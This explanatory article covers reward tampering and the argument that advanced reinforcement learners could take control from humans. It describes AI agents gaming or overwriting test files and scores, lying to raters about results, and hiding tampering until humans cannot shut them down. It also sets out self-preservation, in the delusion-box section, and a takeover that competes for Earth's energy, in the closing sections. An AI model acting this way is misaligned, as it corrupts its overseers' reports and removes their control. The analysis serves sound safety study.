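# Reward tampering by advanced reinforcement learners as a route to AI takeover

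## Reinforcement learning, reward, and what counts as tampering with it

Reward tampering occurs when a machine-learning system gets a high score by altering the process that scores it, rather than by doing the intended task. The idea comes from research on reinforcement learning (RL), a kind of training in which a system's actions are scored and it becomes more likely to repeat those that scored well. The score, called the reward, stands in for what the designers want. For example, a cleaning robot might earn a point for every clean room, and a program that writes software might earn one whenever its code works.

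Some researchers think that an AI built to maximise reward would, once capable enough, gain more by seizing the process that delivers the reward than by satisfying the people who run it. It would then have a reason to stop those people from taking the process back. Michael Cohen, Marcus Hutter and Michael Osborne published the best-known version of this argument in 2022, and the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio has made a related case since 2023. The result would be takeover, in which AI systems gain control that humans cannot take back. Whether the argument works, in general or for the language models behind today's chatbots and coding agents, depends a good deal on what reward is, what receives it, and which acts count as interfering with it.

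### Actions, rewards and how far ahead they count

In reinforcement learning (RL), an agent is a program that chooses actions, and its environment is everything those actions affect. After each action the agent receives an observation and, at least some of the time, a reward. In the Hear This Idea podcast interview *Michael Cohen on Input Tampering in Advanced RL Agents*, Cohen describes the agent's job as learning how its past actions and observations lead to later rewards, then choosing the actions that bring in the most reward. The agent's policy is the rule that picks its next action. In current systems the policy is usually a neural network, a large mathematical function whose behaviour depends on adjustable numbers called weights.

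*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) introduces the reinforcement learning loop with a thermostat that has to keep a room at 70°F. The thermostat can only turn the heater on or off. It receives a reward of 1 whenever the room is within two degrees of the target and 0 otherwise. At first its policy is roughly random and the temperature swings. After many rounds of trial and error, training produces a sensible policy, such as turning the heater on below 70°F and off above it.

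An episode is a set of actions that training scores together: one game of chess, say, or one programming task. Within an episode, an action gets credit for the rewards that come after it as well as the one it earns on the spot. The sum is the return:

G_t = r_t + γr_{t+1} + γ²r_{t+2} + …

Here r_t is the reward at step t, and γ (gamma) is the discount factor, a number from 0 to 1 that gives later rewards less weight. The textbook survey *Reinforcement Learning* (2024) works through a case with γ at 0.99, where a reward of 1 counts for 0.86 if it arrives after 15 steps and 0.84 after 17, so the quicker route is worth more. By the same formula, a reward of 1 that is 1,000 steps away counts for about 0.00004. With γ at 0, the agent is myopic and considers only the next reward. Where the length of an episode is fixed and known, designers can set γ to 1 and count every reward in full.

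An agent's horizon is how far ahead it takes rewards into account. The survey matches a discount factor (γ) of 1 − 1/T to an agent that expects to last about T steps. If a step takes a tenth of a second, a γ of 0.95 means a horizon of two seconds. Seizing a reward process is presumably a long project that requires effort well before it brings any reward, so an agent with a two-second horizon has nothing to gain from it. Cohen remarks that ordinary supervised learning, in which a program gets credit only for labelling each item correctly, is in effect very myopic RL.

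### How developers train a language model

A language model's training begins without any reward in this sense. Developers first train the network to predict the next token (a word or piece of a word) in an enormous body of text. The resulting base model continues text and does little else. Lambert gives one such model, Llama 3.1 405B, the opening "The president of the united states in 2006 was". It names George W. Bush, then continues with text about the governor of Florida, executive orders and the calendar for 2009. Tülu 3 405B, which has had further training, answers in two sentences and stops.

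Part of that further training is plain imitation of example answers. RL follows, and it comes in two main forms.

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) starts with people who compare two answers to the same prompt and choose the better one. Developers train a separate network, the reward model, to reproduce those choices. It assigns each answer a number, and the gap between two numbers gives the probability that a person would prefer one answer to the other:

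P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r_A − r_B))

If answer A scores 2 and answer B scores 1, the formula gives A a 73% chance of winning the comparison. Scores of 5 and 4 give the same 73%, since only the difference counts. The language model then writes answers, the reward model scores them, and the training algorithm shifts the weights towards answers like those that scored well, usually with a penalty for moving too far from the starting model. *Mathematical methods of reinforcement learning* (2026) treats the language model as the agent and the reward model as its environment. Unlike the thermostat's environment, which is a room, this one is only an estimate of what people would like.

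The other form replaces the reward model with an automatic check. A short program compares a mathematical answer with the known result, or runs code against unit tests, which are small programs that run the code on inputs with known correct outputs and check the results. Often the reward is 1 if every test passes and 0 if any fails. In Lambert's description, training samples several answers to each question, adjusts the weights to make the correct ones more likely, and repeats this on the same questions hundreds or thousands of times. OpenAI's o1 and DeepSeek's R1 were the first models trained this way successfully on a large scale, and the rest of the industry soon followed.

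In standard RLHF, an episode consists of one prompt and one answer. The reward is for the complete answer, developers usually apply no discounting, and the answer doesn't affect which prompt comes next. Episodes are longer when the work runs over many turns, as a coding agent's does, but training still credits each action only with rewards from the current task.

The reward also doesn't normally reach the model, as the essay *Models Don't Get Reward* points out. The model acts, the episode ends, and the training process computes a score and uses it to alter the weights. The altered network begins the next episode with no record of the score. A coding agent can run the visible tests and read the results, but those results are observations like any others. Commenters on the essay added some exceptions. Many RL methods train a second component, the value function, directly on the rewards to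 predict them, and it often shares weights with the policy. Decision Transformers, a less common design, take a desired reward as an input.

The phrase "RL agent" covers two rather different things. Cohen describes a program that predicts rewards and plans to get them. A language model trained with RL has been shaped by past rewards, and it may or may not contain anything that aims at future ones. Supporters and critics of the takeover argument disagree about whether this training tends to make a model plan for reward, and this is one of their main disputes.

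A model's weights usually stay fixed after release, so no further reward changes them, but its outputs can still adapt. *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models* (2025), a survey, describes systems in which one model repeatedly revises its output based on another model's grades, and the grades can keep rising while the real quality falls. Some models also continue training after release. Cursor's *Real-time RL for Composer* describes how the company, which makes a coding tool, collects billions of tokens of user interactions with its Composer model, distils them into reward signals, and produces a new version of the model about every five hours. In such a system, customers help score the model, whether or not they know it.

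### The reward channel and two ways to abuse it

The reward channel is the chain of things that connects the state of affairs designers care about to the number used in training. For the thermostat, the channel runs from the air in the room through a thermometer to a line of code that compares the reading with 70, and then to the memory that stores a 1 or a 0. The channel is longer in Cohen's picture of the ultimate RL problem, where a person at a computer reports how happy they are with the world and an AI acts on the world to raise the reports. Each link is a physical thing that an agent with enough reach could act on.

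Suppose the thermostat also controlled a small heat lamp. It could earn full reward in a freezing room by pointing the lamp at the thermometer. This is reward tampering, and so is rewriting the code to accept any temperature. Reward hacking does not interfere with the reward channel. For example, if the code checked the temperature only at noon, a policy that heated the room for half an hour before noon would earn full reward while the thermometer and the code worked as their makers intended.

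The difference matters for the takeover argument because an agent that controls the reward channel sets its own score, and anyone who tries to repair the channel threatens that score. The reward an agent can get by hacking depends on a particular flaw in the scorer, which designers can patch.

Reward hacking is a better-known term than reward tampering. *Pressure, Context, and Machine Self-Control* (2026) traces the recognition of reward hacking as a practical safety problem to a 2016 paper by Amodei and others, and its formal definition to a 2022 paper by Skalse and others. Several recent papers on language models distinguish hacking from tampering in much the same way. In *Alignment Tampering* (2026), hacking means exploiting loopholes in the reward function, for example by writing long or flattering answers, and tampering means manipulating the rewarding process itself. In *Proof-of-Use*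 (2025), hacking means exploiting a badly specified objective, and tampering means manipulating the reward channel.

Both draw on *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (Everitt, Hutter and colleagues, 2021), which is still the most careful treatment of what tampering is. Hutter later co-wrote the 2022 takeover paper. The 2021 paper splits tampering into two kinds according to which part of the channel the agent interferes with. The reward function is whatever turns information about the world into a number, typically a computer program. Reward-function tampering is improper influence on that program's code, its output, or the human feedback that trains it. Some researchers call the last of these feedback tampering. Input tampering leaves the program intact and corrupts the information that reaches it. In one of the paper's imagined examples, a self-driving car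 finds a bug in its GPS receiver, makes itself appear to have arrived, and stops driving.

Everitt and colleagues illustrate both kinds in a grid where an agent pushes rocks and diamonds around. The designers want diamonds in a goal area and no rocks. At each step the reward is

R = a × (diamonds in the goal area) + b × (rocks in the goal area),

where a and b are settings of the reward function. The settings start out wrong, so that rocks pay and diamonds don't. If the agent visits the square where the user stands, the settings change to the intended ones, a = 1 and b = −1. But the settings also sit on squares of their own, and stepping on one of these flips its value between −1 and +1. The best policy for a plain reward-maximiser is to make both settings +1 and bring in rocks and diamonds alike.

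In the input-tampering version, the agent sees only four squares, and its reward is the number of diamonds in its latest view of the goal area. Some squares in the grid add a fake diamond to the view, like a picture taped to a camera lens. An agent scores highest by filling all four squares of its view with fakes and then walking to the goal.

The paper's main tool is the causal influence diagram, which uses shapes for an agent's actions, the things they affect, and the rewards, and arrows to show what influences what. In an ordinary RL problem, one arrow leads from the action to the next state of the world, and another from that state to the reward. If the agent can modify the reward function, the diagram also has a shape for the function's settings, with an arrow into it from the action and an arrow out of it to the reward. The action can then affect the reward through the world or through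 the settings. Users care about the world and hardly ever about the settings, so they want the agent to take the route through the world, but the objective doesn't favour that route.

In the diagram for input tampering, the added shape represents the relationship between the world and the observation. The agent's action can change that relationship, which changes the observation that determines the reward. Everitt and colleagues point out that if the agent and the reward function share the same observations, an agent that corrupts them also blinds itself, which discourages tampering. Separate observations remove this deterrent. A language model's scorer normally works from its own inputs, so a coding agent that feeds it false results can still see the real ones.

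If a route is missing from one of these diagrams, the agent has no incentive to tamper by that route, and most of the paper describes designs that remove the routes. Where a route is present, the agent may still have no incentive to use it. For instance, it would gain nothing by changing a reward function that already gave full marks for everything. The diagrams also depend on somebody's decision to label one part of the world as the reward function. In the grid, a square that holds a setting is physically like any other square. Everitt and colleagues count an act as tampering when it breaks conditions that the designers took for granted, such as the agent not dodging the user, so whether something is tampering depends partly on what the designers had in mind.

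Wireheading, an older word for tampering, goes back to experiments that Olds and Milner published in 1954. Rats pressed a button to send current through an electrode in the brain's pleasure centre, and kept pressing it at the expense of food and sleep. Some writers use the word only for tampering with the reward function, while others use it for the whole family of problems.

### One coding agent, four shortcuts

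A coding agent in training might be asked to write a function that converts dates from one format to another. A scorer, the program that grades its work, runs twenty tests on the function and writes the fraction passed to a results file. The training process takes the reward from that file. On some tasks, a human rater also grades the agent's summary of its work. If the agent can't get the function to work, it could take any of four shortcuts.

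The agent could hard-code the answers by reading the twenty tests and writing a function that returns the twenty expected dates and fails on everything else. This is clearly hacking, because the tests run as written on the function the agent produced and give a high score to something nobody wanted. Everitt and colleagues explicitly exclude this sort of gaming from tampering, and *EvilGenie* (2025), a benchmark of programming problems with easy ways to cheat, counts it as reward hacking.

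An agent that overwrites its recorded score, for example by editing the results file to show that it passed everything, is clearly tampering in the strict sense if the training process reads that file. Everitt and colleagues treat the scoring program's output as part of the reward function. *Alignment Tampering* discusses the need for training to use the file in connection with the best-known experiment of this kind, by Denison and others in 2024. Language models in that experiment manipulated files that defined a reward function, which looked like tampering, but no reward changed because training did not use those files.

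Usage is inconsistent when an agent edits the test file. The tests are the part of the scorer that turns code into a number, so weakening them looks like reward-function tampering, but much of the recent work on coding agents calls it reward hacking. *EvilGenie* puts test-file edits under the same heading as hard-coded answers. Thaman (2026), in *Reward Hacking Benchmark*, tested 13 frontier models on tasks that offered shortcuts, ranging from skipping a verification step to altering the evaluation functions. In *From Rebound to Remedy* (2026), the researchers deliberately gave a model write access to its evaluation environment, and the model rewrote the test function to print a success message instead of checking anything. The paper presents this as a testbed for reward hacking, though the model's edit is a clear case of interfering with a reward function.

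Two facts would settle most of these cases: whether the scorer uses the file the agent edits, and whether the agent is allowed to edit it. If the scorer keeps its own copy, the edit doesn't change the score and at most shows a willingness to cheat. Permission matters because programmers routinely delete faulty tests from projects they maintain, and an agent with the same job may do so too. If the scorer uses the file and the agent isn't allowed to edit it, the edit is tampering, even if a benchmark's title calls it something else.

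Some tricks are hard to classify even then. In *Steering RL Training*, the model can submit code that defines a function with the same name as the one that runs the tests, and so replaces it. The model edits no files and only submits an answer, as the task asks, but that answer disables the scorer. The researchers who built the loophole think people could make a similar mistake by accident when setting up a training environment.

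The agent could also persuade the human rater. This case is hard because the rater is supposed to respond to what the agent writes. An accurate, well-organised summary of good work is a legitimate influence on the grade. Flattery and padding are hacking in the usage of *Alignment Tampering*, since they exploit tastes the rater already has. A false statement that all twenty tests passed fits input tampering better, because it gives the rater a false picture of the code. If the agent gradually shifted the rater's standards, and developers then trained a reward model on the resulting grades, that would be feedback tampering, which Everitt and colleagues group with tampering with the reward function. A single paragraph of a summary could do some of each. Everitt and colleagues also report, as a hypothesis, Russell's suggestion that social media algorithms may already influence users' emotions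 to generate more likes. If that is true, and if the intended task is to serve useful content, they would call it tampering.

The online essay *Confusion around the term reward hacking* separates exploiting a misspecified reward, which can only happen in training, from task gaming, which means cheating on a task that the prompt describes. Task gaming includes hard-coding answers, overwriting tests, and adding a sentence to an answer to tell an AI judge that it deserves a high score. A model can do any of these after release, when it is no longer receiving reward, and it may have learned to do them through something other than a faulty reward. The essay mentions experiments in which models learned to game tasks even though the training outcomes were all labeled correctly. An observer who sees a released model rewrite a test file therefore knows what it did to the scorer, but needs further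 evidence to show that it was seeking reward.

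## Why reward data cannot tell an agent what its reward stands for

The takeover argument assumes an agent that pursues reward. To plan for reward, the agent has to form a view of what the reward depends on, and its designers hope it will settle on the thing they care about. Cohen, Hutter and Osborne (2022), in *Advanced Artificial Agents Intervene in the Provision of Reward*, argue that the agent may instead conclude that the sending of the reward itself satisfied the designers, and that no observation can refute this.

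Their argument rests on six assumptions, which Cohen goes through in order in the Hear This Idea interview. Four of them support the claim that the agent would discover it can earn reward by interfering with the reward channel. The other two concern whether it could then overpower the people in its way.

### A box, a camera and two explanations of reward

Cohen begins by assuming that the problem of measuring what people want is solved. Suppose a magic box displays a number between 0 and 1 that is always an accurate measure of how good the world is, as a fraction of how good it could be. A camera points at the box, and a character-recognition program turns the image into a number, which the agent receives as its reward. The agent has to learn from experience what its actions do, because nobody gives it a model of the world as programmers can give a chess program the rules of chess.

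The box rules out a common explanation for bad behaviour by reward-maximisers, that someone specified the reward badly. Cohen dislikes the term "specification gaming" because it implies that more careful thought would have prevented the trouble. Here the number on the box is perfect, so any trouble must come from how it reaches the agent.

Cohen says he has seen no convincing way to turn a sentence, such as an instruction to make the world better, into a program that chooses actions as the sentence intends, though he doesn't call it impossible. Language models now follow written instructions, which weakens his objection. But developers train them to do so partly on scores, and those scores have their own reward channel.

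Suppose that on three successive steps the box displays 0.61, 0.64 and 0.63, the camera sees those numbers, and the agent receives them as rewards. One hypothesis that explains this record is that reward equals the number on the box. Cohen calls this the distal model, because the box is far from the agent's own computation. Another hypothesis, the proximal model, is that reward equals the number the camera sees. The terms come from a philosophical puzzle called the problem of distal content.

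Both models predict 0.61, 0.64 and 0.63. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating beliefs on evidence, shows what the record does to the agent's opinion of them:

P(distal | record) / P(proximal | record) = [P(record | distal) / P(record | proximal)] × [P(distal) / P(proximal)]

The two models give the record the same probability, so the fraction in the first bracket is 1, and the record does not change the agent's relative confidence in them. A million more steps would not change it either, provided that the camera always recorded what the box displayed.

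The agent can tell the two models apart by making the box and the camera disagree. Suppose the box has just displayed 0.63, and the agent puts a card marked "1" between it and the camera. The agent has no reason to think that the world has become perfect, so the distal model predicts a reward of about 0.63, while the proximal model predicts 1. The program reads the 1 on the card through the camera, and the agent receives 1. In an article for The Decoder, Cohen and Hutter write that past rewards then no longer all match the number on the box, so the agent turns to maximising the number that its camera sees.

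The University of Oxford's *Future AI could present a serious danger to humans* gives the example of an agent that gets reward when its camera detects a human smile. The agent glues a printed photograph of a smiling person onto the camera and finds that it still gets reward.

No experiment of this kind could give the agent evidence that its reward depends on the number on the box rather than on what the camera sees. The program computes the reward from the camera's image, so the agent can make the reward differ from the number on the box, but not from the number in the image unless it interferes further along. If it changed the number carried by the wire from the character-recognition program, it would find that reward follows the wire. Each test can only move the agent's explanation towards later links in the reward channel, further from the state of the world.

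Cohen's agent concludes that the box never mattered because its algorithm counts whatever number arrives as reward. A person who held up the card would instead say that it had fooled the camera. A different agent could treat the incoming number as a report about something hidden, such as the true number on the box. To that agent, the card would have produced a false report, and the distal model would survive the experiment. But the agent would need some reason to trust some reports over others. If its only information about its goal arrives through the channel, the data can't supply that reason, and the designers would have to build it in. Cohen and colleagues make the general point that the agent "can never disambiguate the message from the referent".

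The argument applies to any agent that learns about its goal from some observation and can act on the physical process that produces that observation, even if the observation is not a number labelled as reward. Cohen's example is a chatbot that treats phrases like "perfect, that's great" as evidence that it is doing what it should. It could come to aim at the user's satisfaction or at the arrival of those words through the microphone.

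### Assumption 1: human-level guesses about where reward comes from

The first assumption is that a sufficiently advanced agent will form hypotheses about the origin of its reward at least as well as people do. Cohen argues that many difficult and valuable tasks require an agent to work out its goal while it works on the task. He imagines an agent that plays a long series of video games, 50 rounds of each. To do well, it has to spend the first few rounds of every new game guessing what earns points and testing the guesses, then use the remaining rounds to collect points. An agent that only repeated what had worked in earlier games would do worse.

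In the University of Oxford account, Cohen says that if people can work out some possible answers to how an agent's actions lead to reward, a very advanced agent can be expected to notice them too. People have thought of the proximal model of the box and the camera, so we can expect such an agent to think of it as well.

The assumption is weakest for agents that don't need to learn their goal as they go. Cohen accepts that a trained policy could do well at certain narrow tasks without explicitly reasoning about what it needs to accomplish. An agent can also learn the wrong goal and stick to it, which is a well-known failure. In an example from one of Cohen's interviewers, a star always sits at the right-hand edge of a game during training, and the agent learns to go right. When the designers move the star, the agent still goes right.

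Cohen replies that such a closed-minded agent would be less capable. A better one would try whichever goal seemed more plausible and change course as soon as it saw the result. But he adds that in some of these experiments the agent presumably can't do that, because it no longer sees any reward. This limits the assumption a good deal, since a language model normally sees no reward even in training, and after release there is usually none. The assumption applies more naturally to an agent that gets feedback of any kind while it works than to a network whose weights never change.

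An agent could also believe the proximal hypothesis and not care. Critics who think trained models generally don't pursue reward see this possibility as the main flaw in the argument.

### Assumption 2: planning that values information

A test is worth running only if its result could change what the agent does afterwards, and only if enough time remains for the change to matter. In an extreme case Cohen gives, an agent thinks one explanation of its reward is a billion times more likely than the other and cares only about its next five rewards, so it shouldn't run a test. An agent should run one if the two explanations are about equally plausible, the test would sacrifice little reward, and the agent will be acting for a long time. The second assumption is that advanced agents are likely to plan in this way.

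Cohen thinks that normal progress in reinforcement learning will probably produce such planners, either by explicit design or through a training process that searches over policies, but he doesn't think this is inevitable. He has designed a theoretical agent that violates the assumption. It acts on the worst case among the models it finds plausible, which discourages it from trying anything new. He had to construct this agent deliberately, but he is reluctant to rule out someone arriving at something similar by accident.

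The clearest example of an agent that satisfies the assumption is AIXI, a theoretical design by Hutter. It considers every environment that a computer program could generate, gives more weight to those with shorter programs, and picks the action with the highest expected reward. *Embedded Agency* (2019) explains that AIXI may explore for the value of the information because it cares about future reward. The paper also explains that AIXI is uncomputable, so no computer could ever run it. How closely a real system would approximate this kind of planning is an open question.

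But the agent may not need much planning. Many reinforcement learners try actions partly at random, and such an agent could block the camera by accident and learn from the result.

### When the test pays

A made-up example shows how little the agent has to believe in the proximal model for a test to be worthwhile. Suppose the agent earns a reward of 0.7 a step by improving the world and could earn the full 1 by controlling what the camera sees, a gain of 0.3 a step. It gives the proximal model a prior probability of 0.01, so it is 99% confident that the box is what counts. To run the test, it gives up 1 unit of reward, about what it earns in a step and a half of work.

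If the distal model is right, the test gains nothing. If the proximal model is right, the agent gains 0.3 on every step it has left. With N steps left, the expected gain is 0.01 × 0.3 × N, or 0.003N, which exceeds the cost of 1 once N is above 333. In general, with prior probability p, gain g and cost c, the test pays when

N > c / (p × g).

With the same gain and cost, other priors give these results:

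| Prior probability of the proximal model | Steps needed before the test pays | Time at one step a second |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 7 | 7 seconds |
| 0.01 | 333 | 5.5 minutes |
| One in a million | 3.3 million | 39 days |
| One in a billion | 3.3 billion | 106 years |

For an agent that discounts later rewards, the 333 steps correspond to a discount factor (γ) of about 0.997. These figures are all invented, and nobody knows what prior a real system would have, but the example shows that an ordinary preference for the distal model is not enough to stop an agent from testing. An agent with a horizon of a few minutes would test a hypothesis it thought 99% likely to be false. Only an enormous preference for the distal model makes the test pointless, and the next assumption covers that case.

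### Assumption 3: no overwhelming bias towards the distal model

Cohen's third assumption is that the agent doesn't start out considering the distal model far more plausible than the proximal one. His reasoning is based on simplicity. In a scheme like AIXI's, each extra binary digit in the shortest program for a hypothesis halves that hypothesis's prior probability. If the proximal model needs 7 more digits than the distal model, it starts out about 100 times less likely, and if it needs 30 more, about a billion times less likely.

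How many digits it takes to specify a hypothesis about reward depends on what else the agent has to know. An agent that does useful work in the world needs a detailed model of computers, cameras and infrastructure. The hypothesis that reward is the number the camera records then adds few digits, since the camera is already in the model.

Chess is Cohen's example of a case where the assumption fails. A chess-playing agent can explain its rewards with the very short hypothesis that it gets reward when it wins. The alternative is that a computer on a planet called Earth is simulating the game, and that reward arrives when this computer evaluates the game as won. The added detail makes the hypothesis longer without helping the agent play chess. An agent that planned rationally would take the distal model for granted and spend no time on the question. It would also have trouble running an experiment,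 since it can only move pieces. Cohen imagines it choosing its pawn moves to send a message to whoever is watching.

The chess agent can therefore be extremely good at its task and never consider tampering. Cohen stresses that the assumption can hold or fail for the same agent, depending on its environment and on how people give it reward. The deciding factor is whether the task requires the agent to understand the physical world that contains the reward channel.

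One of Cohen's interviewers suggests creating the bias by holding a sheet of paper in front of the camera a few times during training and telling the agent that those rewards don't count. Cohen asks how the agent would receive this information. Suppose the operators press a button whenever a reward is wrong. The button's signal must reach the learning program, so it becomes part of the reward channel. The proximal model then becomes "reward is what the camera sees, as long as nobody has pressed the button", which fits the whole record as well as the unchanged distal model does.

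This reply seems right about what the data can rule out, and it doesn't depend on the button. If the operators corrected the card's number by hand, the data would still fit a proximal model in which reward is the number the operators leave in the record. Any correction has to pass through some physical step, and a hypothesis can always include that step.

The reply doesn't settle how plausible the surviving model would be. Cohen grants that the button makes the proximal model a bit more complex while the distal model stays the same, and that enough changes like this might stop an agent from considering the proximal model at all. He would like people to investigate this. But the complexity may not keep adding up. An agent that had to list ten kinds of correction would need a long hypothesis, but "reward is whatever number ends up in the training record" covers all ten. An agent that knew how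 its training worked could easily find that description, so the method looks more promising for agents that don't know this.

Cohen's agent starts with few assumptions when it works out where its reward comes from. A language model, by contrast, has already read an enormous amount of human text before reinforcement learning begins. That text mentions working code and satisfied customers far more often than numbers in memory cells, so "they reward me for working code" may be a very natural hypothesis for the model. Cohen does allow for prior knowledge. He agrees that an agent familiar with video games would sometimes find one hypothesis far better than all the others. His interviewer gives the example that a shiny, round yellow thing is probably a coin.

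But human text also covers cameras, faulty sensors, students who cheat, and reward tampering itself. The assumption is about how the two models compare, and wide reading makes both easier to think of. A well-read agent might not need the card. An engineer who knew how the box, the camera and the program were connected would say that the reward is the number the camera sees. The proximal model correctly describes where the number comes from, and broad knowledge makes that easier to see.

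An agent can know this without aiming at the camera. A salesperson who knows that their commission depends on a database may still prefer to make sales. In this sense, human concepts could favour the distal model as a description of what the agent is trying to do. Cohen would see only a difference in wording, since he treats saying that a chess program believes reward comes from winning as equivalent to saying that it just wants to win. He thinks the first wording is more useful because it makes clear that the outcome needs an enormous bias towards the intended goal.

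For a language model, then, whether the third assumption holds depends more or less on what training has led the model to aim at. We can't settle that by counting the bits in a hypothesis, because nobody knows how to describe a neural network's prior in those terms.

### Assumption 4: cheap experiments

The fourth assumption is that the agent loses little by testing the two models. Cohen thinks this is very likely to hold, because a brilliant agent can usually come up with an easy experiment, such as briefly holding up a card, and an agent doing economically useful work in the world has many more options than a chess player.

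The assumption fails for myopic agents, which care only about the next few rewards. A one-step experiment that would be negligible over a million steps takes up a fifth of a five-step horizon. In the example above, even an agent that thought the two models equally likely would expect to gain only 5 × 0.5 × 0.3 = 0.75 from the test over five steps, less than the reward of 1 it would give up to run it. Cohen agrees that a sufficiently myopic agent shouldn't behave as he describes, and he notes that developers already use myopic reinforcement learning.

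A more awkward problem for the agent is that people may be watching its test. Cohen himself says that if an agent did something short of taking over the world to control what its camera saw, people would "get in a fuss" and turn it off. He is describing an agent that already exploits the proximal model, but an operator who sees a robot holding a card in front of its own camera may turn it off before finding out whether it is only running a test.

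Now suppose the test carries a probability q that the operators notice and shut the agent down, in which case it would lose the 0.7 a step it was earning. The expected loss is then about 0.7 × q × N, and the expected gain is still about 0.003 × N. Both grow in proportion to N, so a longer future doesn't make the test more worthwhile. If q is more than about 0.4%, the expected loss exceeds the expected gain however long the agent expects to run. An agent that thought the two models equally likely would accept a risk of up to about 18%. The assumption is therefore more likely to hold for an agent that can experiment discreetly, or that already takes the proximal model seriously, than for one under close supervision that starts out doubting that model.

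The agent may also get the same evidence by accident, without running the experiment. If a reflection on the glass made the camera read 0.63 as 0.68, the reward would be 0.68. An agent with another view of the box would then have evidence against the distal model without having done anything suspicious. Real sensors misread things fairly often, so a real agent's record might never show the perfect match between box and camera that the thought experiment assumes. Supervision that stops the agent from holding up cards wouldn't prevent it from getting evidence this way.

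### The delusion box

Other researchers had reached a similar conclusion earlier, with a shorter argument. According to *Delusion Box*, an online reference entry, the AI safety writer Eliezer Yudkowsky had argued that AIXI would find ways to control its reward channel instead of doing what its users were trying to train it to do. In *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents* (2011), Ring and Orseau worked out the idea for several agents modeled on AIXI.

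The delusion box is any mechanism that lets an agent alter its own inputs before they reach it. At each step, the agent acts on the ordinary environment and also supplies a small program, which the box applies to whatever the environment sends back. The initial program changes nothing. A reinforcement learner's input consists of a reward between 0 and 1 and other information, so the agent can supply a program that replaces the reward with a constant 1.

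Ring and Orseau calculate when it would do so. Let P be the probability the agent gives to the existence of a delusion box, and r̄ the average reward it expects if there is a box and it doesn't use it. By using the box it can expect at least P. Without the box it can expect at most P × r̄ + (1 − P), even if it would earn full reward in every world that has no delusion box. The first amount is larger when

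P > 1 / (2 − r̄).

An agent that earns 0.7 a step honestly will switch to tampering by the time its confidence reaches about 0.77. For an agent that earns 0.95, the threshold is about 0.95. Either agent may switch earlier, because the calculation makes the most favourable assumption about honest work.

The formula applies to an agent that is already fairly sure the shortcut exists. Ring and Orseau say in a footnote that the agent doesn't know in advance that it can control its inputs. They assume that it has already explored its environment and that P is as high as the argument needs. The four assumptions of 2022 are mostly an attempt to fill this gap by giving reasons why an agent would think of the shortcut and investigate it while still considering it unlikely. The threshold in the worked example can be as low as 0.01 because it is the confidence needed to try an experiment, whereas the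 2011 threshold of 0.77 is the confidence needed to abandon honest work. The newer argument also shows where the conclusion should fail, as it does for chess programs and myopic agents. The delusion box can't show this, because its designers put the shortcut in the environment from the start.

Ring and Orseau compared the reinforcement learner with an agent that seeks a fixed goal, an agent that tries to predict its inputs, and an agent that tries to learn as much as possible about its environment. The goal-seeker and the predictor would use the box, but they would blind themselves by doing so, because they have to replace the information they receive as well as the reward. The knowledge-seeker would mostly leave the box alone, because its goal, unlike the reinforcement learner's, depends on learning about the outside world, and it can't do that from inputs it wrote itself.

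Another possible solution is to define the agent's goal over its model of the world, so that a false input doesn't count as success. Bill Hibbard proposed this approach, which he called model-based utility functions. *Wireheading, the Delusion Box and Model-Based Utility Functions* defends it as the natural way to avoid wireheading. The paper concedes that the agent needs an accurate model, but replies that an agent with a bad model has simpler problems, such as mistaking a pistol for a hair dryer. Under the 2022 argument, such an agent faces a different difficulty. Its goal is unambiguous if its designers can specify it in terms of the world. But if the agent has to learn the goal from data that people send it, the ambiguity between the box and the camera returns, because the sending of the data is also part of the world.

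The 2011 paper then drops the assumption that the agent is immortal and lets the environment read and rewrite the agent's code. Ring and Orseau look at a simple version in which the reinforcement learner either keeps its own program or is replaced by a "simpleton" that always does the same thing and receives a reward of 0. An agent with full knowledge of its environment would set the delusion box to give a reward of 1 at every step for as long as its code survived. Its best behaviour is therefore identical to that of an agent whose only task is to preserve its own code. The proof covers only this special case, but Ring and Orseau think it reasonable to expect much the same of agents that have to learn about their environment. They suggest that an agent in this position might look for a safe state by hiding, negotiating, or eliminating threats.

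## From controlling the reward to taking control from humans

Once Cohen's agent has settled on the proximal model, it can get full reward with almost no effort by putting a card marked "1" over the lens. The first four assumptions lead only to this point. An agent that only looked at the card would be useless, but it wouldn't threaten anyone. To show that the agent would come into conflict with humans, the 2022 argument needs two more assumptions and some reasoning about shutdown.

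### Why a card over the lens is not enough

Cohen points out in the Hear This Idea interview that people would switch off an agent that tampered with its camera without first taking over the world. An agent that values rewards far into the future would lose nearly all of them if it were switched off.

Suppose the agent gets a reward of 0.9 per step from honest work and 1 per step with the card in place, and people take 100 steps to notice the card. The agent would get 100 from using the card and nothing afterward. Honest work would give it 90 over the same period, but could continue for a million steps and give it 900,000. The card is the better choice only if it stays up for more than 90% of the time the agent cares about. So the agent has reason to leave the lens alone until it can also stop people from taking the card down.

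Because any agent with a long-term goal has some reason to avoid shutdown, one of the interview's hosts asks whether the confusion about the camera matters. Cohen answers that it affects what the agent would do with its power. An agent that believes its reward depends on the magic box might also seek power, but the box measures how good the world is, so raising its number is good by definition. If the reward comes from a person who reports how satisfied they are, an agent with the distal model has a reason not to take over, since the person might be unhappy about it. An agent with the proximal model can enter the number itself and doesn't need the person.

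### Ever smaller gains in security

Cohen thinks an agent would keep working to protect its reward even after it had put an end to human interference. When another host suggests that the agent could just seal off its surroundings and hold up pieces of paper, Cohen asks what happens if a comet comes. In their article for The Decoder, Cohen and Hutter write that asteroids, cosmic rays and meddling humans could damage the camera, and argue that more energy can always reduce the risk a little further. In an example Cohen gives, the agent takes an action that reduces its chance of missing full reward over the next million years from one in a million to one in ten million.

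Reducing a tiny risk further is worth more than it looks when a million years of reward are at stake. If a failure would lose all of that reward, a one-in-a-million risk has an expected loss of one year of full reward. At one in ten million, the expected loss is about five weeks, so the improvement is worth nearly eleven months. The next tenfold improvement is worth about a month, and the one after that about three days. The gains keep shrinking but never reach zero, even with discounting. For an agent that looks only ten years ahead, the first improvement is worth nearly five minutes of reward.

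A person would stop long before this, because people are reluctant to use so much effort and energy. Cohen says it's unclear how to build that reluctance into an agent that only picks actions to maximise reward. Designers could subtract a penalty for energy use from the reward, but applying the penalty would become one more step in the reward channel, and an agent that controlled the channel could cancel it. Including the penalty in the agent's planning might work better, if designers could define energy use in terms of the agent's own model of the world.

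Cohen and Hutter describe people competing with an extremely advanced agent for "every joule of usable energy on Earth", which the agent would use for a fortress around its camera. According to the University of Oxford account, people would have no energy left for things like growing food.

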